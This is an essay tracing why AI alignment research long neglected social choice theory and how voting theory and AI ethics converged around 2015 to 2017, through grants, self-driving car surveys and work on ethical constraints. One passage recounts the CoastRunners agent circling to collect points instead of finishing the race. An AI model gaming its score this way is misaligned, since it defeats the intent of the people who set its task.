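The best-documented explanation is that Yudkowsky thought it premature to ask what an AI should want. His 2004 essay divided the work into three problems: keeping a machine's goal stable while it rewrites its own code, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a goal system that does not wipe out humanity by accident. He considered the first the easiest and the third the hardest. Without a technical solution, he argued, the designer's intentions would not affect the outcome. Someone might train an AI to make people smile and get a solar system covered in tiny smiley faces. He therefore compared arguing about what the AI should want to "planning the Victory Party After The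 Revolution" before there was any prospect of winning.

He also thought such arguments were dangerously enjoyable, so on SL4, the mailing list where much of this discussion took place, he allowed only donors to the Singularity Institute to debate what CEV would decide. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of debate, $50 bought a month, $200 bought a year, and $1,000 bought a pass that lasted until the Singularity.

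The fee explains less than it seems to, because it did not apply to people who pointed out a problem or discussed the technical side. Yudkowsky told readers to look at the proposal's structure, not its content. Whether the AI adds up utilities, holds an auction or requires a two-thirds majority is a question of structure, so a voting theorist could have discussed it without paying. The warnings may have put voting theorists off anyway, but that is a guess.

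Yudkowsky had another reason to postpone voting. He regarded votes as a poor guide to what people want until people had grown wise enough that their decisions matched what they would want on reflection. He expected direct votes to replace CEV at that point. Voting, the subject social choice theorists know most about, therefore came last in his plan. Arbital places it later still, because it presents CEV as a goal for a later AI, after a first one that carries out only limited tasks.

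### One human and one robot

Mathematical models of alignment usually included only one human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's values, but only the human knows those values. The robot has to infer them from the human's behavior.

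In their example, the robot makes office supplies for a human who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot's only difficulty is that it does not know θ. The human first makes two items, which gives the robot a hint about θ. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Fifty of each is always worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if θ is above 5/9. By the same reasoning, it should make only staples if θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

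Adding another person creates a different difficulty. Suppose the robot works for Ann, whose θ is 0.9, and Ben, whose θ is 0.3, and that their values are on a common scale.

| The robot makes | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 27 | 108 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 9 | 63 | 72 |

The robot makes paperclips if it maximises the total, but 50 of each if it does as well as possible for whoever does worst. Even perfect knowledge of both people's values would not settle which it should do. Ben also has a reason to mislead the robot. If he convinces it that he cares only about staples, it will calculate totals of 81, 100 and 99 and switch to 50 of each, which is worth 50 to him instead of 27. In the two-player game, the human has no such motive, because whatever is good for the human is equally good for the robot. Hadfield-Menell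 and colleagues call this a key property of their model, since it gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

In the related work section of their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues remarked that it would be interesting to extend their model to a robot that serves a group whose members may have competing objectives. Both men returned to this idea in July 2020 in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), where they and their co-authors noted that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games and that people may act strategically. This is good evidence that leading researchers saw the problem and left it for later, though they did not say why.

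Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that most technical safety research had dealt with "single/single delegation", in which one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system. Perhaps, they say, this was because getting a machine to do what even one person wants is still hard in many areas. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, likewise attribute the focus on "one-to-one" cases partly to technical difficulty. They name two kinds of proposal that went beyond such cases, one based on social choice and the other on Yudkowsky's idea that people's views might converge. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, still thought that the alignment literature did not sufficiently distinguish an AI that serves its operator from one that serves society.

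Treating an institution as a single stakeholder can hide disagreement within it. Critch and Krueger do so if the institution is united enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open when that is reasonable. If a company's directors disagree about what its AI should do, someone has to resolve this before the one "human" in the model has values for the robot to learn.

### Hoping that people will agree

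If everybody ends up wanting the same thing, any rule that respects unanimity will give the same answer, and social choice theory has little to add. Some of the hope placed in CEV rested on such agreement, since Yudkowsky expected knowledge and reflection to remove much disagreement.

His thought experiment about programmers from al-Qaeda shows why the hope is attractive and why one should be suspicious of it. The programmers worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they advise him to extrapolate people's wishes a fair distance, which they believe will lead everyone to see the truth of Islam. An atheist could accept the same advice, expecting everyone to end up an atheist. Each side can support the procedure because each expects to win, but at least one of them is wrong.

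But Yudkowsky did not count on full agreement. He wrote that a grand unifying theory of what people should care about was quite unlikely. He also set out rules for weighing majorities against minorities, which he would not have needed if he had expected no minorities. The hope of agreement seems more likely to have affected his readers. Gabriel and Ghazavi list convergence and social choice as separate approaches, whereas Baum treats CEV as a case of social choice. Someone who thought of CEV as an alternative to voting would have had no particular reason to read about voting. This is an inference, and it would be hard to test.

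### Leaving the ethics to society

Baum suggests a less flattering motive, which he calls the abstention justification. Some designers would rather not think about ethics themselves, so they "pass the buck" to society and hope to get an ethical machine anyway. He finds this consistent with a remark by Russell that AI researchers had shown little interest in the social effects of their work. If that was the motive, the neglect makes sense, because a designer who turns to society to avoid moral choices will not be keen to learn that choosing how to consult society is itself a moral choice.

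Baum does not quote a designer who admits to this, and what people wrote at the time suggests a more respectable motive. Tarleton argued that programming in any specific moral theory would raise both philosophical and "immediate ethical difficulties". Yudkowsky comes closest to such an admission when he writes of his younger self, "I flinched away from addressing the problem of Friendliness content", meaning the question of what a friendly AI should value. But his reason was fairness, since he thought programmers had no special moral privileges. He also recognized that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and thought the programmers could only do their best "not to be jerks" about it.

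### How elections differ from AI systems

Even someone who opened a textbook on voting might have given up on it, because its elections looked so little like the decisions an AI makes. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016), a paper on building ethical limits into decisions that people and machines make together, lists the differences.

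| | Usual assumption in voting theory | Common situation in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of options | Few options and many voters | Often far more options than voters |
| Form of the options | Names on a list | Combinations of features |
| Links between features | Separate issues are independent | A preference about one feature may depend on another |
| Form of the preferences | Each voter ranks everything in order | Some options tie and others are not comparable |
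| Missing information | The rule receives every preference | Preferences may be missing or imprecise |
| Computation | Usually a side issue | A central concern |

When each option is a combination of features, adding features soon produces more options than anyone would rank. Ten yes-or-no settings on a household robot give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

The shortcut of voting on each feature separately can give a poor result when the features depend on each other. Suppose five passengers must choose a road and a speed for a driverless car. Two want to drive fast on the motorway, two want to drive slowly on a country road, and one wants to drive slowly on the motorway. The motorway wins by three to two, and so does driving slowly. The car therefore drives slowly on the motorway, which was the first choice of only one passenger and may seem to the other four like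 the worst option.

These obstacles only partly explain the neglect. Greene and colleagues also report that researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting software agents) were increasingly interested in reusing results from social choice, and had found they needed to adapt them. Those researchers treated the differences as something to work on. AI researchers had also developed compact ways to record linked preferences such as "on a country road, I prefer driving slowly".

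The differences have remained since the fields met. A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of replies, and the people who train it compare only a tiny fraction of them. According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer must therefore generalise from the replies that people have judged to other replies, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from a small group of raters to the wider population. An ordinary election doesn't involve the first two kinds of generalisation. Social choice research on language models has still flourished, so the mismatch seems to have made the work harder without putting researchers off.

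### Arrow's theorem as a dead end

The two fields may also have stayed apart because people outside social choice theory knew only one of its results, Arrow's theorem, and took it to mean that no fair way of combining preferences exists. Someone who believed that would see little point in reading further.

The surviving writing suggests a milder effect. lukeprog and the anonymous poster of 2013 both looked for a way past the theorem, but they focused on escaping impossibility and hardly explored the many usable rules that remain once one gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. So the theorem may have narrowed the conversation more than it stopped it. The stronger version of the explanation is hard to confirm or rule out, because people who were discouraged at the outset would have left nothing to read.

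Later work shows that asking which of an impossibility theorem's assumptions fail in practice can lead to a way round it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020), a second paper on the same kind of game, offered a way round Gibbard's theorem on strategic voting. Voters normally lose nothing by casting a false ballot. In the paper's model, people first do some work for their own benefit while the robot watches, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. To mislead the robot, a person has to work at something they like less. If the person gives up 4 units of reward to do this and shifts the robot's later efforts by only 3 units in their favour, they end up worse off. The paper shows that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work.

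This condition becomes harder to meet as the robot becomes more productive. If the robot in the example could do ten times as much, the loss from pretending would still be 4 units, but the gain would be 30. The result is therefore least reassuring for very capable AI, but it shows that the theorem was no reason to stop.

### Measuring views and combining them

Baum also saw a division of labour in which each field took for granted what the other studied. Writers on AI ethics concentrated on measurement (how to find out what people value), while social choice theorists traditionally concentrated on aggregation (how to combine those values once they are known).

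This is Baum's reading, but it fits the work described so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot only estimates one person's values and acts on the estimate. Most of the procedure in Yudkowsky's essay concerns what a person's wishes are and how they would change, rather than how to weigh them against other people's. Voting theorists usually start with a complete set of rankings and do not ask how anyone obtained it. A researcher in either field could spend a career on its open problems without needing the other field.

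The division of labour was never complete. Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on preference elicitation, the study of how best to question people about their preferences, including work from the early 2000s specifically on voting. Voting theorists had therefore studied measurement well before most alignment researchers asked them about it. The division of labour probably explains the separation best in combination with the single-human models, because a researcher with only one person to measure can finish without ever considering how to combine different people's preferences.

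### Whether serving one person should come first

The neglect may also have been sensible. The best argument for it is that an AI that cannot reliably serve one person cannot serve many. However a group reaches its decision, somebody still has to get the machine to carry it out. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe an agent that researchers trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, collecting points and crashing into things, and never finished the race. A unanimous vote for finishing the race would not have changed the agent's behaviour if the scoring system had stayed the same.

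Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made this division explicit. They proposed training a model to predict what a user wants from the user's feedback, and then training an agent to score well on that model. They used the term "preference payload" for the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow and how to trade off different users' preferences, and left these questions outside the paper's scope "despite their obvious importance". They argued that, given enough feedback, their method would work for any ethical outlook or legal system. On this view, someone can supply the aggregation rule later, and work on the single user will be useful whichever rule they choose.

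Critch and Krueger accept that the single-person problem is hard, but they object that the time between solving it and needing to solve the next one may be very short. Once a powerful AI system works for one person, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own. There would then be many people and many systems, but the methods available would have been designed for one of each.

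Critch and Krueger consider the optimistic view that people might manage the transition by ordinary political means, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. A pessimist can point to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms interacted in ways that sent prices plunging. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know which precedent is the better guide. They recommend working out the technical side of the many-person problem in advance, because a period of instability would be a bad time to start.

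Another reply is that nobody can put off the question of whose views count, because designing an AI for one person already answers it. Baum points out that if a designer builds an AI alone and chooses its ethics alone, only that designer's views count. An AI that faithfully obeys its operator likewise gives the operator all the say, including over things that affect other people. Korinek and Balwit imagine a man called Mark who builds a recommendation system to keep users on a social network. The system does exactly what he wants, but it also increases political polarisation, which he knows about and ignores. A better method of aligning AI with Mark would not help the people who have to live with the polarisation, and might make things worse for them.

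This reply undermines the idea that work on a single user is neutral about whose values count. It does not refute the technical argument, since a machine that nobody can direct is no use to Mark or his neighbours. But the technical work may not carry over to several users as neatly as Leike and colleagues hoped. Ann and Ben's robot could not estimate each person's values with the two-player method and then add them up, because the presence of a second person gave Ben a reason to mislead it. A method of learning from people that relies on their honesty may need rebuilding when they compete.

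The argument for starting with one person is also an argument about how alignment researchers should spend their time. That was a serious consideration in 2004, when Yudkowsky knew of only a handful of AI projects that might stumble into this territory. It never gave social choice theorists much reason to stay away, since few of them would otherwise have been working on reward functions. By 2018, Leike and colleagues could at least cite two papers on the question they were setting aside, one by Baum and one by Mahendra Prasad, both less than two years old.

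## What brought them together between 2015 and 2017

Three of the early papers that connected social choice with AI ethics acknowledge grants from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that tries to steer new technology away from large-scale risks. They are by Greene and colleagues, Baum, and Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017). The last of these, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, suggested using a vote among models of several people's moral values to decide what an AI should do. The acknowledgements don't show whether the researchers would have written the papers without the grants.

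### The 2015 grants

On 15 January 2015, CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, announced that Elon Musk had donated $10 million, which the Future of Life Institute would distribute for research on safe and beneficial AI (CSER, 2015). The institute received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May (Future of Life Institute, 2015). On 1 July it named 37 winning projects, which would share about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Musk's donation covered $6 million of this first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could pay for, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

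The three grants behind the papers were:

| Lead researcher | Project | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Francesca Rossi | Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems | $275,000 |
| Vincent Conitzer | How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence | $200,000 |
| Seth Baum | Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence | $100,000 |

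Together the grants come to $575,000, about 8% of the round. Two of the project descriptions mention combining preferences. According to *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016), Rossi, who wrote the 2016 paper with Greene, planned to replace ordinary preference aggregation with a procedure that also checks the result against ethical principles. Conitzer's team said it would "use and extend game theory and social choice theory" to weigh conflicting moral considerations, according to *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016). In his abstract, on the Future of Life Institute's page for the project, Baum proposed to map the ways people might build a superintelligence and to estimate how likely each step was. The abstract does not mention social choice, so the institute supported Baum while he wrote about the subject but did not pick him for that purpose.

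Open Philanthropy regarded the programme as the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. That probably mattered, since the people who knew voting theory were academics with other things to work on. Rossi said at the time that the programme filled a gap in international funding because it emphasised both safety and work across disciplines. Her own team included a psychologist and a philosopher. Small budgets may also have helped. Expert reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure was one reason some strong groups withdrew and deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Voting theorists need little computing power, so they may have been less deterred, but this is a guess.

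The institute's grants seem to have started some of this work early, but they were not the only money available. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the 37 projects could have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most could. Conitzer also had support from the US Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation and a Guggenheim Fellowship. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that chooses between car crashes by combining the views of 1.3 million people. Its listed funders were the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, two Sloan fellowships and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, but not the institute.

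### Surveys about self-driving cars

Noothigattu and colleagues took their subject from a debate that had recently reached the newspapers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans what a self-driving car should do if it could avoid ten pedestrians only by crashing and killing its passenger. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, recruiting people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paying them 25 cents each. The samples ranged from 182 to 451 people and add up to 1,928.

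Most people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save more lives. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to kill one passenger than ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths), the median answer for how a car should behave was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% supported killing the passenger to save one. Approval was weaker, but persisted, when people imagined a relative in the car with them.

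But people did not want to own such a car. When they imagined themselves and a relative as the passengers, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 out of 100, and 50 for a car that would protect them. In another survey, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. A car programmed to kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to drive, but only 33 as a car to buy.

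Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. For example, in a hypothetical town of 10,000 people with one car each, suppose that once a year a random car must kill either its only passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, ten people die each year, and each resident's risk is about 1 in 1,000. If every car minimises deaths, one person dies, and the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. But whatever the other cars do, a resident can remove the 1 in 10,000 risk of being sacrificed by their own car by buying one that protects them. If everyone does this, each resident faces the higher risk of 1 in 1,000.

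The people surveyed mostly did not want a law that binds everybody, although that is the usual remedy and residents who thought only about their own safety would vote for one here. Even when the car could save ten lives, average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale. The median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government regulated its choices this way and 59 if it did not. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that regulation might increase deaths overall by delaying cars that would prevent many ordinary accidents. However, the last survey asked people to picture themselves inside the car, alone or with family, and they might have liked the law better if they had also pictured themselves as pedestrians.

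The survey questions were hypothetical, the respondents were not a representative sample, and the scenarios left out the uncertainty of real crashes. The researchers also expected opinions to shift. Still, the surveys show that it is difficult to program a car with "what people want", because people gave different answers when asked what was right, what they would buy and what the law should require.

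### Whose preferences to program

Philosophers had discussed similar cases for decades as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They used it mainly to test theories about what one person ought to do. A car manufacturer must instead write a rule in advance that thousands of cars will follow and that affects people with conflicting interests. Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that might make the decision: buyers, manufacturers and governments. If buyers choose, each decides for their own car and pedestrians have no say. If a government chooses, pedestrians have a say as voters, but a majority can impose a risk on passengers who object. Choosing between these arrangements means choosing an aggregation rule, although the survey paper does not use the term or recommend a rule.

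Self-driving cars also gave researchers less reason to put the question off. Yudkowsky's view that such debates were premature was reasonable for a superintelligence, but less so for cars that companies were already testing on public roads. Conitzer told an interviewer that researchers could make real progress on how a self-driving car should choose between hitting another car and endangering a pedestrian, because the problem "doesn't require superintelligent AI".

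The public debate grew during 2016. *Science* printed the surveys in its 24 June issue with a commentary by Joshua Greene, as The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars* notes. Greene discussed carmakers' poor incentives to be open about their choices, and what would change once cars acted as a coordinated system instead of individually. His commentary is one of the publications from Rossi's grant, and Kumar lists the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mail* among the newspapers that cited it.

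On 12 October 2016, according to MIT News, *Wired* published a conversation about AI between President Barack Obama and Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, where Rahwan also worked. Obama thought that machines with general intelligence were still a reasonably long way off. He described a car that can swerve to miss a pedestrian but may then hit a wall and kill its owner. "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" he asked, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*. He did not mention voting, but he was asking who should decide as well as what the car should do. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the interview on their first page as a sign of public interest.

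### Voting theorists with suitable tools

Public interest in a moral problem drew in voting theorists partly because some of them were already moving in this direction. Rossi had co-written a 2011 book on preferences "between artificial intelligence and social choice" and a 2014 paper on combining people's preferences when some outcomes are not feasible. The step from impossible outcomes to morally forbidden ones is fairly short. Baum had used his three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation in a 2009 article on discount rates, which economists use to weigh future costs and benefits against present ones.

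Conitzer had been working with other colleagues on what they called crowdsourcing societal tradeoffs, and they presented this work at AI conferences in 2015 and 2016. Slides by Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues, also titled *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of asking how many gallons of gasoline someone must use to do as much harm as producing one bag of landfill trash. People will disagree, and an obvious way to combine their answers is to take the median. But with several such questions, the medians can contradict each other. Suppose three people answer 1, 2 and 4 gallons. Asked how many square metres of cleared forest are as bad as one gallon, the same three people answer 5, 1 and 2. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 5, 2 and 8 square metres of forest per bag, with a median of 5. But the medians for the two original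 questions are 2 gallons per bag and 2 square metres per gallon, which multiply to 4. The group's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent, much as in Condorcet's paradox.

Other researchers came to the same subject through machine learning. With the institute's grant, Conitzer's team tried to predict people's moral ratings of short scenarios. In one, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk, and people rate how wrong this is from 1 to 5. Kumar reports that by September 2016 the team's best program was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But even a perfect program would sometimes predict that people will disagree. In its slides, the team listed this as a concern about the approach and said it raised "social-choice theoretic questions". Researchers who tried to learn human morality from data thus ran into the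 problem of aggregating people's judgments, whether or not they had planned to study it. One member of this team had already worked on that problem for years.

### The order of events

The dates help to separate causes from things that merely happened at about the same time.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 15 January 2015 | CSER announces Musk's $10 million |
| 17 May 2015 | Full proposals are due |
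| June 2015 | The car surveys begin |
| 1 July 2015 | The institute names the 37 projects |
| October 2015 | The survey paper first appears online |
| February 2016 | Greene and colleagues present their paper at a major AI conference |
| 24 June 2016 | *Science* prints the surveys and Greene's commentary |
| 17 July 2016 | The journal *AI & Society* receives Baum's paper |
| September 2016 | Kumar's page on Conitzer lists a preliminary version of the 2017 paper |
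| 12 October 2016 | *Wired* publishes the Obama interview |
| Early 2017 | Conitzer and colleagues publish their paper |
| September 2017 | Baum's paper appears online, as does a first version of Noothigattu and colleagues' paper |
| March 2020 | *AI & Society* assigns Baum's paper to an issue |

Rossi and Conitzer had to submit their proposals before the car surveys began, so the surveys cannot have inspired their projects. Self-driving cars in general may have, since Rossi's project summary mentions them. The surveys did influence later work. Conitzer and colleagues cite them in their first paragraph, and by January 2017 Rossi (2017) was listing self-driving cars as one of two scenarios for her project's future work, alongside navigation that relies on information from many drivers. Obama's interview came too late to prompt any of the three papers that the institute funded, but it is evidence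 of how far the debate had spread.

Baum submitted the paper five months after Greene and colleagues presented theirs, but its official date is 2020, so readers may take it for a response to the work of 2017 and 2018. The long delay in printing also makes the revival look more drawn out than it was. Wright (2016) reports that Greene and colleagues' paper was among the winners of a competition for innovative ideas at the conference, so other AI researchers noticed the subject early.

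### Whether AI ethics was growing anyway

A simpler explanation is that work on AI ethics and safety of every kind was increasing, and some of it was bound to involve social choice. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes a new era that began shortly after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The book, which Musk and others praised, and the rapid progress of deep learning attracted researchers and money.

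This is partly right, because the institute's programme was a product of that growth. But growth alone would have produced more of the same kinds of work, in which social choice had hardly featured. Baum's search found one brief discussion in about thirteen years. At that rate, a literature ten times as large with the same interests would have produced two or three such discussions between 2016 and 2018. At least five whole papers appeared in those years: the four already described, by Greene, Conitzer, Baum and Noothigattu and their co-authors, and one by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on allocating donated kidneys. The comparison is rough, since Baum's search was narrow and a rate based on a single discussion is very uncertain. A proper test would need yearly counts of papers on AI ethics and the share that use social choice.

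Four of the five papers have Rossi, Conitzer or Ariel Procaccia as an author. Conitzer and Procaccia were two of the five editors of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, and Rossi had worked for years on combining preferences. If general growth were the main cause, more of the authors would probably be newcomers to social choice.

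## Ethical constraints on votes and votes on moral judgements

In 2016, Greene and colleagues proposed a design in which people and machines vote on what to do and ethical principles limit the result. Conitzer and colleagues, who drew on the same grant programme, proposed in 2017 that a machine learn several people's moral judgements and then combine them, for example by a vote.

### Constraints and conditional preferences

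A voting rule can treat every voter fairly and still produce a terrible outcome. In the slides *Moral Preferences*, Rossi mentions a butler robot that should make dinner but should not cook the cat if the fridge is empty. None of Arrow's conditions would rule out cooking the cat if the household voted for it.

Greene and colleagues proposed writing ethical principles in the formats that AI researchers already used for preferences. The simplest is a hard constraint, which each option either satisfies or violates. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable match hard constraints to duty-based ethics in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (2017). An action is impermissible if it violates a constraint, permissible if it is one of several that satisfy them all, and obligatory if it is the only one that does.

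A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, so a system with several of them needs a way to aggregate the scores, even if one person wrote them all. Suppose one plan scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness, while another scores 0.5 for each. If the system adds up how far each plan's scores fall short of 1, the first plan is better (a total shortfall of 0.9 against 1.0). If it judges each plan by its worst score, the second is better. Loreggia and colleagues associate adding up with utilitarianism, and using the worst score with the view that one violation should affect the quality of the entire option.

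A CP-net (conditional preference network) lists preferences about one feature at a time, other things being equal, and each preference can depend on other features. The preference for driving slowly on a country road, mentioned earlier, is one example. The format is compact but leaves some comparisons open. Rossi's slides describe a diner who prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, red wine with meat, and peaches to strawberries. The best menu is fish, white wine and peaches, but the CP-net does not determine whether it is worse to get the wrong wine or the wrong fruit.

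Real actions also have uncertain results. If "do not kill" ruled out any risk of killing, driving would be forbidden. Greene and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the probability that an action breaks a rule, but they do not give a figure.

### Nine passengers in a minibus

Greene and colleagues want to replace ordinary preference aggregation with a "fusion" of preferences, moral values and principles, in which preferences cannot override the principles. They give no formula for it. A small example shows how much depends on the missing formula. Nine people share a driverless minibus and rank three ways of getting home:

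| | Five passengers | Three passengers | One passenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | Country road, fast | Motorway | Country road, slowly |
| Second choice | Country road, slowly | Country road, slowly | Motorway |
| Last choice | Motorway | Country road, fast | Country road, fast |

Two voting procedures can obey the same hard constraint and still choose different routes for the minibus. Suppose the constraint forbids driving fast on the country road, which is the first choice of five of the nine voters. If the system counts first choices and then moves on to the runner-up, the minibus takes the motorway, which has three votes to one for driving slowly on the country road. If the system deletes the forbidden option before anyone votes, the five vote to drive slowly on the country road, and that option wins by six to three.

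Greene and colleagues also ask whether a system could treat the principles as the preferences of a "dummy agent", in effect a tenth passenger. Suppose this passenger ranks driving slowly on the country road first and driving fast on it last. Under plurality, the fast option still wins, with five votes out of ten. Under the Borda count, the nine passengers' ballots leave the fast and slow options tied at 10 points, with 7 for the motorway, so the dummy's ballot makes the slow option win. A single vote therefore protects a principle only when the passengers' vote is close. Enough extra votes would protect it, but would also let the dummy choose among the permitted options, a choice that a hard constraint leaves to the passengers.

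Rossi's slides show several places where morality could enter a vote: each person's own ethical ordering, an ordering that belongs to the society, and a set of shared principles. Rossi also proposes a condition for judging the result: if someone adopts a more moral ranking, the collective choice should become more moral too. Plurality voting can violate this condition. Suppose the moral ordering of dinners puts lentils above eggs and eggs above veal. Five people vote for eggs and four for veal, so eggs win. If two of the five then switch to lentils, veal wins with four votes to three for eggs and two for lentils.

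### Who writes the principles

Greene and colleagues say that the values should suit the place where the machine acts and always align with those of humans. They do not say which humans, who would write the principles down, or what should happen if the passengers disagree about the speed rule itself. Whoever wrote that rule had more power over the minibus than five of its nine passengers together. That may be proper if a parliament wrote it, but less so if the manufacturer did.

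Greene and colleagues cite Aristotle's point that rules sometimes give an unacceptable result or fail to cover a case, so a good judge must correct or supplement them. They sketch a system in which some agents apply simple rules, others make limited cost-benefit calculations, and the outcome depends on a weighting of the two. They do not say who would set the weights. The idea comes from evidence that the human brain makes both kinds of judgement and then judges which to trust.

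Two years later, in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) discussed the question under its own heading, "Who Decides the Ethical Boundary?", but answered it mainly with further questions, such as how a system could adapt to different cultures and to changes over time. They want consumer associations, civil society groups and policy makers to take part, but they offer no way of combining these groups' views. They still list turning the 2016 proposal into "concrete processes and mechanisms" as an open problem.

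### Measuring the distance from an ethical ordering

Rossi's group made more progress on the narrower question of how far one person's preferences depart from an ethical ordering already supplied. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, compare two CP-nets by going through every pair of options. A pair adds 1 to a total if the CP-nets rank it in opposite ways, and nothing if they rank it the same way or neither ranks it. If only one ranks it, the pair adds a penalty of at least 0.5 but less than 1. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net ranks gives a distance between 0 and 1.

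Suppose a driver prefers the country road to the motorway and likes to drive fast on both, and the ethical ordering is the same except that it ranks slow driving above fast driving on the country road. The four options form six pairs. The two orderings rank fast and slow driving on the country road in opposite ways, which adds 1. The ethical ordering places the slow country road above the fast motorway, while the driver's CP-net doesn't rank that pair, which adds 0.5. The other four pairs are ranked the same way in both, so the distance is 1.5/6 = 0.25.

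Rossi and Mattei describe how a system would use this number. If the distance is below a threshold, the person's own preferences decide. Otherwise the system works down the person's ordering until it finds an option that meets a second threshold for an acceptable compromise. With a first threshold of 0.3, the driver in the example could speed along the country road. Most of this driver's preferences are unobjectionable, and the distance averages over all of them, including pairs of options that will never matter. The distance is therefore a poor substitute for a hard constraint when a single violation is serious.

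Computing the distance exactly took about 33 seconds for two CP-nets with nine features, whereas two approximations each took 0.027 seconds. Loreggia and colleagues tested the approximations on randomly generated CP-nets because they lacked real data. One approximation was wrong about which of two CP-nets was closer to a third about 9% of the time, and the other about 13%.

The more accurate approximation sorts the options like words in a dictionary, by the first feature, then the second, and so on. This gives much more weight to features at the top of the list. With ten yes-or-no features and no conditional preferences, the formula puts two people who disagree only about the first feature 512/1,023 apart, and two who disagree only about the last 1/1,023 apart. Listing "injures a bystander" tenth instead of first therefore makes it count 1/512 as much. The other approximation does not depend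 on the order, which seems a good reason to accept its higher error rate in ethical applications.

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports a further set of experiments in which conforming to the ethical ordering did not significantly worsen decisions, judged by the person's own preferences. That is encouraging for cases where ethics and preferences mostly agree, but decisions must get noticeably worse by that standard when the two conflict directly, as they did for the five passengers.

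### Moral judgement as a game

Designers could train a machine on dilemmas and people's answers to them instead of writing principles for it. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable considered this but worried that the machine might be unable to explain its judgements and would inherit any bias in the data. Conitzer and colleagues were more hopeful about learning, which they discussed alongside an approach based on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions by several parties with different interests. They wanted a general method because they doubted that separate rules for each application, such as cars or kidneys, would serve AI well in the long run.

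Their main example of the game-theoretic approach is the trust game. Player 1 receives $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and passes it to player 2, who may return as much as he likes. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 gets $150, and if player 2 then returns $75, player 1 ends with $125. A purely selfish player 2 would return nothing, so a purely selfish player 1 would give up nothing. In experiments, people generally give money in both roles.

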